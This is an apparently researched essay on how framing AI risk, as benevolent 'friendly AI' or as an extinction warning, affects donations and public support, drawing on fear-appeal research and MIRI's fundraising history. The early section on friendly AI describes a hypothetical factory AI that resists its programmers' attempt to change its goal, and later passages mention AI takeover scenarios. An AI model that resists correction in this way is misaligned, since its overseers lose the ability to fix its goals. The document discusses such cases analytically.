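# "Friendly" AI or doom: how the framing of AI risk affects funding and public support

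## The claim, its terms and how it can be tested

Organisations that work to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to explain their purpose to donors, lawmakers and the public. Some describe their goal as an AI that will reliably do good. Others start from the danger that a sufficiently capable AI might kill everyone. People who work on the subject often say that the hopeful description is easier to explain and to raise money with. This belief affects what a charity puts at the top of its website and whether a campaign for new laws mentions extinction.

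### The claim and its relatives

The strongest version of the claim is that the same organisation, with the same staff and aims, will raise more money, get more people to understand and believe its argument, and win more support for safety measures if it proposes to build a benevolent AI than if it warns that AI may kill everyone. The usual reasoning is that a plan gives people something to want and fund, whereas a prediction of extinction leaves them doubtful or resigned. The comparison must keep the organisation the same because a company that promises a helpful AI also has a product to sell, so its success with investors would not show that the wording made the difference.

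Nobody seems to have set the claim out in full. It is more a common belief in the field than one author's thesis, and the closest published remarks cover only parts of it. An early example is *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky observed that philanthropic funding depends more on public approval than commercial funding does, so public approval of AI might help non-profit projects catch up with companies. He also feared that if the public turned against AI in general, research on benevolent AI would suffer by association. He allowed that a group that warned only of realistic dangers would do less damage, but thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that such a group would ever exist. He was discussing attitudes to the technology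 and did not compare fundraising messages.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) asked why scholars had done so little systematic work on threats to the whole of humanity. His reasons included the novelty of the technologies, the speculative nature of the subject and, last, an aversion to thinking seriously about a depressing topic.

Later versions of the claim concern other audiences. On the blog Schneier on Security, *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* argues that scientists who could steer AI may come to see it as a lost cause and disengage. Fast Company Middle East applies the claim to AI companies, arguing that brands such as Apple and Google changed public behaviour by leading with "wonder, not worry". According to Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale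 technological risks, has been preparing a free course to train people in hope rather than doom. Even PauseAI's *Communication strategy*, a guide for people campaigning to halt the development of the most powerful AI, tells them to inspire hope. All of this is opinion and advice, so it is good evidence that the belief is widespread, but evidence of very little else.

### Friendly AI and existential risk

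In Yudkowsky's original usage, friendly AI means AI that acts to benefit humans and not harm them, once it can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term describes behaviour, not a particular mechanism such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. The standard is demanding because it has to hold for an AI far more intelligent than humans. A designer therefore cannot rely on the AI being too limited to cause trouble, on feeding it false beliefs or on restraining it by force, and must instead make it want the right things. Researchers now more often use the term "aligned" AI for a similar idea.

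*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article from the Singularity Institute, gives an example of what can go wrong. Suppose an AI in a car factory has a single absolute goal, to paint cars green. The factory switches to red, and the programmers try to change the goal. The AI can foresee that the new goal would lead it to paint cars red, which is a failure by its current goal, so it resists the change. An AI that instead treats its goals as uncertain, given to it by humans who may have got them wrong, would take the correction as useful information.

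The same tendency can also protect people. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) imagined Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill. He would refuse because he does not want to kill people now. An AI that starts out benevolent, and can correctly predict the effects of rewriting itself, should likewise keep itself benevolent. The AI's initial goals therefore matter a great deal.

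This idea is hard to convey in a fundraising letter. "Friendly" suggests a good-natured robot, and much of *What is Friendly AI?* tries to correct that picture. It argues that films mislead people about benevolent machines as badly as about hostile ones, because they portray both as humans in disguise. The part of the claim about explanation may therefore be true of the phrase but not of the concept behind it.

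Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He based the definition on how many people a risk affects and how badly. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. One of his examples is a superintelligent machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked. The definition also covers outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. "AI may kill everyone" is therefore a narrower claim than "AI poses an existential risk", and much easier to picture, so a survey question that uses one wording cannot replace a question that uses the other.

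### Framing and the four kinds of message

Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress. Two accurate articles about AI can frame it differently. An article about cancer detection makes readers think of AI's uses, while one about runaway machines makes them think of its dangers, and whatever is foremost in their minds tends to influence their opinion of AI.

Nisbet and Scheufele's *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues* lists the frames that recur in public arguments about science. In the "social progress" frame, a technology improves the quality of life or solves problems. In the "Pandora's box" frame, it calls for precaution because it might cause a catastrophe, or it is already out of control, like Frankenstein's monster. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) applied both frames to AI in an experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In a separate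 study, Brewer and his co-authors surveyed a nationally representative online panel, and respondents brought up both frames themselves.

The pair is rather coarse for comparing friendly AI with doom, though. Nisbet and Scheufele put both the call for precaution and fatalism, the idea that action is futile and there is no turning back, under "Pandora's box". A message urging people to act would then count as the same frame as one telling them it is too late. Dividing messages into four kinds separates the two, which is necessary for testing whether offering a plan makes a difference. The examples in the table are invented.

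| Kind of message | What it stresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit message | The good that AI will do | "AI will help doctors to cure diseases that now kill millions." |
| Remedy message | A grave danger from AI, and a way to avert it | "Advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and our researchers are learning how to build it so that it stays on our side." |
| Warning message | Catastrophe or extinction, with little or no remedy | "If companies go on building more powerful AI, everyone may die." |
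| Present-harm message | Harms that people already feel or that are close at hand | "AI is taking jobs in this town, and chatbots are harming our children." |

A friendly AI proposal is usually a remedy message, though it can look like a benefit message. The 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues, for example, warns early on that an AI could use the resources people need to live, out of indifference rather than malice, and that a broad range of designs could end in human extinction. Only later does it introduce friendly AI, along with the diseases it might eradicate and the nuclear risks it might avert, and then list research programmes and invite collaborators. Without the warning, the research would have no purpose. Even the more exuberant 2001 book, with its hopes of endless growth for every human being, includes a warning, since Yudkowsky wrote that failure would have consequences as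 large as success.

A friendly AI proposal therefore faces the same difficulties as a warning. A listener who finds extinction by machine absurd will probably find a plan to prevent it absurd as well. In a later chapter on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky complained of something like this among AI researchers. He wrote that talking openly about human-level AI was already daring in the field, and that talking about friendly AI as a precaution against catastrophe was "two levels up" from that.

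The difference between a warning and a remedy is also one of degree. The website of the AI Safety and Governance Fund, an American non-profit, opens with the line "AI could end humanity", which on its own is a warning. The next sentence states that the fund is working to prevent this, which adds an aim but hardly a plan. Remedies also differ. PauseAI wants a halt, while Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce and preferred to work on the design of the AI itself. Someone might find a treaty believable and a benevolent superintelligence ridiculous, or the reverse, so a good result for one remedy does not carry over to the other.

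The claim compares two of the four kinds of message, remedy and warning. Much of the evidence that people bring to it compares a different pair. Bingaman and colleagues compared messages about the promise of AI with messages about its dangers, which is close to comparing benefit with warning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on mobilising the public, reports a test in which messages about extinction did worse than messages about jobs and children, which is a comparison of warning with present harm. Both results could be sound and still leave open whether a friendly AI proposal does better than a prediction of doom.

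### What "support" can mean

Studies of framing also differ in which outcomes they measure. Attention is whether people click on a message or read it to the end. Risk perception is how likely or how grave a person judges a danger to be. Policy approval is support for a measure such as mandatory safety tests, and survey respondents give up nothing by expressing it. Willingness to act is a stated readiness to do something, such as sign a petition or call a representative. Donations and investment both provide money, but only investors expect a return.

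Even a careful person can take AI risk seriously without recommending a donation to reduce it. In 2010 a writer on the blog of GiveWell (2010), an organisation that evaluates charities for donors, said that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame many people laughed the subject off. The same writer did not consider donating to the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity to do good.

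One message can raise concern about AI while reducing donations, as an invented example illustrates. A charity sends 1,000 households a plain warning that AI may kill everyone, and sends a control group of another 1,000 households a letter about something unrelated. In the control group, 40% of people rate AI as a grave danger and 12 households donate within the month. Among those who got the warning, 60% see a grave danger but only 8 households donate, because some who might have given now think that nothing will help. Whether the warning succeeded depends on whether the goal was to raise concern or money. Suppose a third group of 1,000 households gets the same warning with a research plan attached, and 50% of people see a grave danger while 20 households donate. The same data would then support the claim about donations but contradict it about risk perception.

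*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a report of an experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore advises people who communicate AI risk to be clear about what they want to achieve. It also matters whether "support" means support for AI or for limiting its risks. According to its abstract, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman and colleagues, measured opinion about developing, funding and banning AI. A participant who favours more funding for AI after reading about its benefits does not necessarily favour funding for AI safety, and may be less willing to accept limits on the technology.

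### Three parts, four sources of evidence

The claim divides into three parts, each of which could be true without the others:

1. Funders prefer a friendly AI proposal to a warning. This would fail if comparable organisations raised as much, or more, by warning.
2. Audiences accept it more readily, in the sense that they understand it and find it credible. This would fail if people who read the proposal found it no clearer or more believable than people who read the warning did.
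3. It wins more policy support. This would fail if the warning moved as many people, or more, to back safety measures.

Historical evidence, chiefly records of who gave money to whom, bears most directly on the first part of the claim. It can show what funders did with real money, but it cannot isolate the effect of the message, because an organisation's reputation, its staff and the state of AI all changed over the same years. In an experiment, a researcher who randomly assigns people to read different messages can attribute a difference between the groups to the messages. Such a finding usually applies only to the wordings compared, to a short time afterwards, and to survey participants who may have little in common with a wealthy donor.

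Message tests by campaign groups can compare many wordings at once to find which ones people consider most compelling. But even the top-ranked message may not change anyone's mind, and the groups that run the tests often have a stake in the result. Finally, opinion surveys can show how many people worry about AI, which policies they favour and how high the issue ranks among their other concerns, but not which message, if any, caused those opinions. A rise in worry might come from a campaign about extinction or from a month of bad news about AI.

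## Psychological theories of why extinction warnings may fail

The case for leading with a hopeful plan usually rests on the idea that people stop listening when they hear of a terrible danger and can do nothing about it. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, disease and road safety. Their theories give some reason to expect a message that offers a remedy to work better than a warning, but their experiments do not support the broader view that frightening messages drive people away.

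### The extended parallel process model

The most widely used theory of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte proposed in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), partly to explain why such messages fail. In this model, people first judge how bad the threat would be (perceived severity) and how likely it is to affect them (perceived susceptibility). Someone who thinks the threat is trivial or remote rejects the message at this point. Anyone else then judges the recommended response (perceived efficacy), considering whether it would work (response efficacy) and whether they could do it (self-efficacy).

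Worthington's textbook chapter *Fear Appeals* gives the example of a message that warns students about falls on icy pavements and recommends ice cleats. A student in Florida may agree that such falls are serious but ignore the message because there is no ice there. A student in Alaska sees the danger but may still reject the message because cleats cost too much.

People who believe that a threat is real and that they can respond effectively act to reduce the danger. Those who believe only in the threat see no useful way to act on their fear, so they try to get rid of it. According to ORAU's plain-language guide, *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, they distance themselves emotionally from the risk or deny that it exists. Witte calls the first reaction danger control and the second fear control.

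The warning "If companies go on building more powerful AI, everyone may die" describes an extremely severe threat. Convincing readers of their susceptibility is harder, because they have to believe that this might really happen. Readers who find it far-fetched dismiss the message without becoming afraid. Those who believe it look for something to do but find nothing in the message, so the theory predicts that they will turn to fear control.

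If the message also proposes friendly AI research, readers who believe in the danger can consider whether the research would work and whether they can help, perhaps by donating. Readers who dismissed the danger never get as far as judging the proposal, so it doesn't affect them. The model therefore predicts that adding a remedy will make a warning more effective only among people who already take the threat seriously, and only if the remedy sounds workable. They may doubt that a superintelligence can be made benevolent.

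The model also fits AI risk less well than it fits the risk of falling on ice. Cleats protect the person who wears them, whereas a $50 donation to AI research does not noticeably change the donor's own chance of survival. Donating is easy, so self-efficacy is high in one sense, but a donor could reasonably doubt that the donation matters.

### What experiments with fear appeals have found

The main evidence on fear appeals comes from a meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler et al., 2015), which pooled results from 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received no message, a neutral one or a milder one.

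On average, the frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If responses follow a bell curve, about 61% of those who got the frightening message would score above the comparison group's average. The effect is modest, but Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. These findings count against the claim that doom repels people as a general rule.

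Messages that addressed efficacy, by telling people that the recommended action would work or that they could manage it, had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for messages that did neither. Since the second figure is still clearly above zero, the averages do not support ORAU's warning that fear appeals can backfire if they do not explain how to reduce the risk. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000), an earlier synthesis, found the most defensive reactions to messages that combined strong fear with low efficacy. The two findings are compatible, since a message can make some readers defensive while persuading a larger number.

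*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) later examined the two kinds of efficacy separately, using 158 comparisons and 19,736 participants. Fear appeals had more influence on intentions and behaviour when they included information that the recommended action works. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no detectable difference. This is the most encouraging result in the fear-appeal literature for friendly AI proposals, because a research plan consists almost entirely of information about how the work would succeed, and few donors expect to do the research themselves.

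In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones. The difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24, which is wide enough to include a useful gain or a real loss. If the result carries over to AI, a campaigner who moves from warning of "a serious disaster" to warning of "the end of humanity" would probably see little benefit or harm.

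It is doubtful that these findings apply to warnings about AI extinction. The comparison groups received either no message or a milder one, so the experiments show that a warning can work better than saying nothing, but not how it compares with a hopeful message. Fear appeals, as researchers define them, also always recommend an action. Even the messages without an efficacy statement told people to stop smoking or get a vaccination, which most readers presumably already believed would help. A bare prediction that AI will kill everyone recommends nothing, so the experiments did not test that kind of message. The participants were also young, averaging about 23 years old, and well over half of the samples consisted of university students.

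There is also little evidence about how fear appeals affect behaviour that takes effort or money. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and its fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Researchers still disagree about what the literature as a whole shows. Worthington follows Peters, Ruiter and Kok, who concluded in 2013 that fear works only if people already have high efficacy or the message strongly raises it. Bigsby and Albarracín say that Peters and colleagues' estimate of that effect on behaviour rests on just six comparisons.

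### Three proposed barriers

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors argue that extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

The first barrier comes from terror management theory, which holds that awareness of death causes deep anxiety, and that people manage this anxiety by defending their self-esteem and their culture's worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention but then trigger these defences, leading most to dismiss it.

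Tannenbaum and colleagues could test three predictions from terror management theory because 89 of their 248 samples had received a message containing the word "death". Two of the predictions concerned behaviour that raises or lowers self-esteem. The third was that messages about death would work better after a delay, once people's initial defences had faded. The results supported none of the three predictions.

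One result in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data is more favorable to the theory. Among people tested on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that did not. The researchers treated the two effects as equal because their confidence intervals overlap, but the overlap is slight, and a direct test would probably have found a difference. The messages also differed in topic and in many other ways, so the mention of death may not explain the gap. Even with the smaller effect, messages that mentioned death persuaded people on average.

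The evidence for the theory's best-known experimental result is weaker. In the original experiment, published in 1994, Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States to one who criticised it. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated the procedure in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and could not reproduce the effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Some defenders of the theory dispute the analysis. The experiment tested whether people defend their worldview, not whether they avoid unpleasant messages, so people may still dislike reading about death. In the theory's favour, *An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model* (2022) favoured a health model based on terror management over Witte's. The evidence for the first barrier is mixed at best, and too weak to support the claim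 that most people will dismiss an extinction warning.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and others in AI safety to act, but they suggest that such people are unusual. If so, the first barrier matters more to a mass campaign than to a charity, which can survive on a few such donors.

The second barrier, exponential growth bias, is well established. If an AI system's ability doubles every four months, it will grow 512-fold in three years. Someone who assumes that it keeps growing by the amount it gained in the first four months will expect only tenfold growth. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments that found the bias even in highly educated people who knew about it. They argue that the bias makes scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic.

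That may be true, but none of the experiments they cite measured how people react to a message about AI. A warning also does not need to mention growth. It can say that a machine far cleverer than its makers might not do what they want. Friendly AI proposals depend just as heavily on the belief that very powerful AI is coming, so the bias is no reason to expect a remedy to do better than a warning.

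The third barrier is the lack of personal reference. Strictly, the self-reference effect is the finding that people remember information better after relating it to themselves, but Trippenbach and colleagues extend it to whether people engage with a message at all. They argue that accepting the danger of an AI takeover feels like a leap of faith because no one has lived through one. People have science fiction instead, which makes the danger easier to imagine but also easier to dismiss as a film plot.

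Of the three, this barrier has the best support from fear-appeal experiments. Messages that stressed only how bad a threat was had an average effect of 0.23, while those that also stressed the reader's own risk had an effect of 0.39. For behaviour alone, Tannenbaum and colleagues found a clear effect when messages combined severity with personal risk, but could not distinguish the effect of severity alone from zero. One experiment in their collection, from 1965, compared threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. Only the threat to the family worked well, but each comparison involved fewer than 30 men, so this result is very weak evidence.

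*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is harder to reconcile with the third barrier. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that mobilised the public, although a full nuclear war was as unprecedented as an AI takeover. They reply that people in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That could be right, but a vivid enough drama might also stand in for experience people lack, in which case better storytelling could overcome the barrier. Either way, a friendly superintelligence is as far from daily life as a hostile one. The third barrier therefore supports messages about present harms, which did best in the paper's own message test, rather than messages about friendly AI.

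### Insensitivity to scale and the value of preventing extinction

The size of the danger may not make up for its strangeness, even though nothing could affect more people than extinction. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, describes a study that asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seem to picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and choose an amount based on how they feel about that picture. Yudkowsky thought people may respond even less well to the subject of extinction, because its size puts them into a different frame of mind. For example, someone who would never hurt a child may say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive.

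Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied this more directly by asking 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. For Bostrom, the step from 80% to 100% matters most because it ends humanity's future. Most participants saw a larger difference between no catastrophe and 80%. They wanted to prevent extinction because of the people who would die, not because of the generations who would never live.

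More participants judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, or told them that humanity would otherwise have a very good future. This suggests that the hopeful part of a friendly AI proposal, apart from any reassurance it offers, would strengthen the warning rather than compete with it. A description of the diseases AI might cure and the lives people might lead gives readers a reason to mind losing that future.

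People also seem to care about preventing extinction. Coleman and colleagues, in *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, surveyed 2,147 people in the United States and China, who thought society should spend far more on it. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would need to be about 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. Reasoned arguments did little to change these priorities. People may therefore be more likely to agree with an extinction warning than to deny it, and the difficulty would be persuading them to give prevention a higher priority.

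### Evidence from other distant risks

Climate change resembles AI risk in that the worst harm is remote for most people and no individual can prevent it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. An intervention that presented the facts in a gloomy style meant to arouse negative emotion raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, by far the largest effect in the study. The largest increase in belief in climate change was 2.3%, from an intervention that made the problem seem closer.

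The researchers also measured how many tedious screens of numbers participants would work through to have real trees planted. No intervention increased this work, and several reduced it, including the gloomy one. Part of the reason could be that people who had just sat through an intervention may have had less patience left. Still, a gloomy message about AI might likewise spread widely online but bring in little money.

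Making a risk feel closer may be more promising than making it sound worse. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. The program writes an opening based on participants' answers to questions about themselves, then suggests phrases as they continue the story. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story began with a 14-month wait to see a specialist, caused by cuts to funding for specialist training. In the second, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life. One control group read a ready-made story on the same subject, and another used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

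| Effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed policy attitudes much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less. They had also replaced the first experiment's two attitude questions with seven that were more sensitive, which could explain some of the gap. In the science experiment, attitudes shifted among people who knew little about the subject but hardly at all among the rest.

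These results support the idea behind the third barrier, that personal relevance matters, and suggest that a message can make a risk feel personally relevant. But neither experiment involved extinction or a request for money. A story in which everyone dies is harder to connect to the reader's daily life than a story about a delayed appointment told by someone who lived through it. A writer could describe the months before the disaster or the reader's part in preventing it. The latter would be a remedy message.

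### Predictions for the evidence on AI

These theories make different predictions about AI messages, but only the extended parallel process model predicts whether a remedy or a warning will work better. An Oxford experiment on fear and hope comes closest to testing that model.

| Theory or finding | What it predicts for AI messages | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Extended parallel process model | A remedy produces more willingness to act than a warning, among people who already believe in the danger | Believers respond equally to both, or the remedy mainly wins over sceptics |
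| Fear-appeal experiments | A warning raises concern and policy approval above the level in a control group | A warning lowers them |
| Terror management theory | A message that mentions death does worse than an equally grave one that does not | The two do equally well |
| Self-reference effect, in its extended form | A present-harm message beats both a warning and a remedy | Messages about extinction do as well as messages about jobs or children |
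| Insensitivity to scale | "Everyone may die" persuades few more people than "millions may die" | The larger number persuades many more |
| Climate experiment | A warning does more for sharing than for donations or effort | A warning raises donations as much as it raises sharing |

To test the first prediction, researchers have to ask participants whether they believe in the danger before showing them any message. Otherwise, if most participants never took the threat seriously, the average result could hide a strong effect among those who did.

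## Donations to AI safety organisations, 2000 to 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, has at different times asked donors to fund building a superhuman AI, research to make such an AI safe, and a campaign to stop anyone from building one. Its fundraising therefore offers the closest comparison of how donors respond to different framings, though much else changed over those 25 years.

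### The Singularity Institute's first donors

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the money. MIRI says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky assumed then that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Between 2000 and 2003 he changed his mind, and the institute turned to the problem of giving AI humane values. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute stated on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The earliest supporters were therefore funding an attempt to build an AI, and safety was one of the features it was meant to have.

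In 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, and by the end of that year Peter Thiel, a wealthy co-founder of PayPal, was backing it. Thiel led a challenge that matched other donations up to $100,000. He also helped pay for the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began in 2006 and covered brain-computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine as well as AI. People who came to the institute through the summit had heard about many technologies, so their gifts are weak evidence of what they thought of friendly AI.

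The next large appeal, named after Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who ran a software start-up, offered to match donations up to $125,000 until 20 January 2011. Anissimov's *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) emphasises the remedy over the danger and never mentions extinction. It tells donors that machine intelligence could transform the world as much as human intelligence already has, "for better or for worse", and that they have an extraordinary chance to encourage a good outcome. Tallinn adds that humans will soon cease to be the most intelligent species and have only one chance to get the transition right.

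The Singularity Institute's appeal did well with people who already knew the arguments. On LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, one reader gave $2,700, the entire balance of a bank account, and another posted a cheque for $13,200. A year later the institute appealed for $100,000. *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (Louie, 2011) promised work on making smarter-than-human AI benefit humanity, but the plans included another summit, a simpler website and a list of open research problems. One reader pointed out that the summit already paid for itself and that a new website was not much of a reason to give. The goal was inspiring enough, but donors could not see what their money would buy.

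### GiveWell's assessment and the institute's reply

People kept asking GiveWell's staff whether the institute deserved a donation. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by co-executive director Holden Karnofsky, called AI's risks enormous but did not recommend giving. In the comments, Karnofsky explained that he could not comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any threshold, however low. He preferred projects with some tangible result expected in the short or medium term, because they are easier to hold to account.

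Early in 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute. According to his notes, the institute had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, of which Thiel had given $250,000, or between a third and a half. When Karnofsky asked what the institute would do with substantially more money, it said it had no immediate plans for more funding, though a project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

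Karnofsky told his hosts that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a friendly one would be astronomically beneficial, but he doubted the team and its approach. He wanted to see impressive achievements such as patents, publications or a commercial product, and suggested speech recognition or translation software. The institute answered that publishing knowledge useful for building AI could be dangerous. This is an awkward position for a friendly AI charity, because the work that would best prove its competence to a donor might, by its own argument, hasten the danger.

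Supporters later complained that the interview was unrepresentative. Louie wrote that Murray ran a student programme and knew nothing about the institute's funding needs. Karnofsky replied in the same thread that the institute's president had put him in touch with Murray, and that the president and the chief operating officer had corrected the notes before publication. Potential donors could still read in the institute's own words that it had no immediate use for their money, and at least one called this a bad sign.

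Karnofsky set out his full case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in May 2012. He made three objections to the institute's argument before he turned to the institute itself.

- **A "friendly" AI would still be extremely dangerous.** Suppose that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof that an all-powerful AI was friendly. Karnofsky still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out first. Cryptographers, he noted, still find errors in proofs of security after decades of practice.
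- **The institute had neglected a safer kind of AI.** Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, in contrast to an agent, which carries out the best action by itself. He thought a very advanced AI could also be a tool, and that the institute was encouraging people to build agents.
- **The scenario was too specific.** The institute's work mattered only if AI made a sudden jump from narrow skills to general superiority. Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

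The last of these is partly an objection to the size of the risk. But Karnofsky also listed more common doubts, such as whether advanced AI was coming soon and whether it would bother to attack people. He wrote that if those doubts had been the only problems, he would have found the case strong enough to invest in.

Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation were blunter. He said it had not argued its case clearly, had few impressive endorsements, and was too confident in its own rationality given its achievements. Its staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. He also suggested that its famous donors might not agree with it. Thiel, for example, seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI will be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky also raised the theft of $118,803 in 2009 from the organisation, whose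 budget that year was $541,080.

Karnofsky nevertheless thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause for philanthropy. He advised donors who cared about it to set money aside in a fund for existential risk and wait for a better organisation. He took the warning about AI seriously but rejected the friendly AI plan, which he thought would increase the danger if it had any effect on it. A charity that had only asked him to help find out how dangerous AI was might have persuaded him more easily, although it would still have had to explain the theft.

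The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had read a draft of the critique and accepted much of its criticism of the organisation. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) reported that the institute had improved its financial controls and that courts had ordered two former employees to repay the stolen money. He admitted that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He said it had concentrated on building a movement because a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year.

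He conceded less about the plan. He agreed that friendly AI is very hard, but thought that not trying would almost certainly produce an unfriendly one. Drawing on a separate reply by Yudkowsky, he argued that tools have hidden dangers too, and that somebody has to understand how a mathematical design will behave in the real world, whether it is for a tool or an agent. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent, because agents are more powerful. He also denied that the case depended on a sudden jump, arguing that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people like, and that research could improve the odds.

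While defending the institute, Muehlhauser, whose job was to raise money for it, listed what made its mission difficult. The danger lies beyond most people's time horizons, is hard to picture, and reminds them of science fiction and apocalyptic religion. The strategy is also complicated and uncertain, whereas the benefit of a bed net is easy to see. The institute had by then offered friendly AI as its plan for a decade, but in his view this had apparently not made the subject easy to explain.

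Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the institute's supporters he met relied mainly on the importance of its goal and argued that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. The institute's leaders rejected that argument and said that people should give only if they found the organisation strong. If Karnofsky's recollection is representative, many donors gave because so much was at stake and needed little confidence in the institute's plan.

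### "Beneficial" AI and the arrival of large donors

In 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had already sold the Singularity Summit and now concentrated on mathematical research. Over the next two years AI risk became a more respectable subject, and the favoured word changed from "friendly" to "beneficial". In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity. That institute distributed the money as grants, many of them to university scientists.

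Musk's gift had a very hopeful purpose, but only a few months earlier he had said publicly that AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity. The gift is a good example of how a warning and a remedy can work in sequence. Musk was already afraid of AI, and the research programme gave him somewhere to put his money. The gift is hard to credit to the positive message alone, because it is unclear why he would have funded the research without that fear.

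MIRI benefited from the same change of mood. In 2015 it described its work as overcoming technical obstacles to "beneficial" smarter-than-human AI, and its summer fundraiser raised $631,957 from 263 donors, the most it had ever received in one appeal (Soares, 2015, *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*). In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, to work on provably beneficial AI. The centre started with a grant of about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, meant to last several years. The grant was roughly ten times the Singularity Institute's annual spending when Karnofsky visited it.

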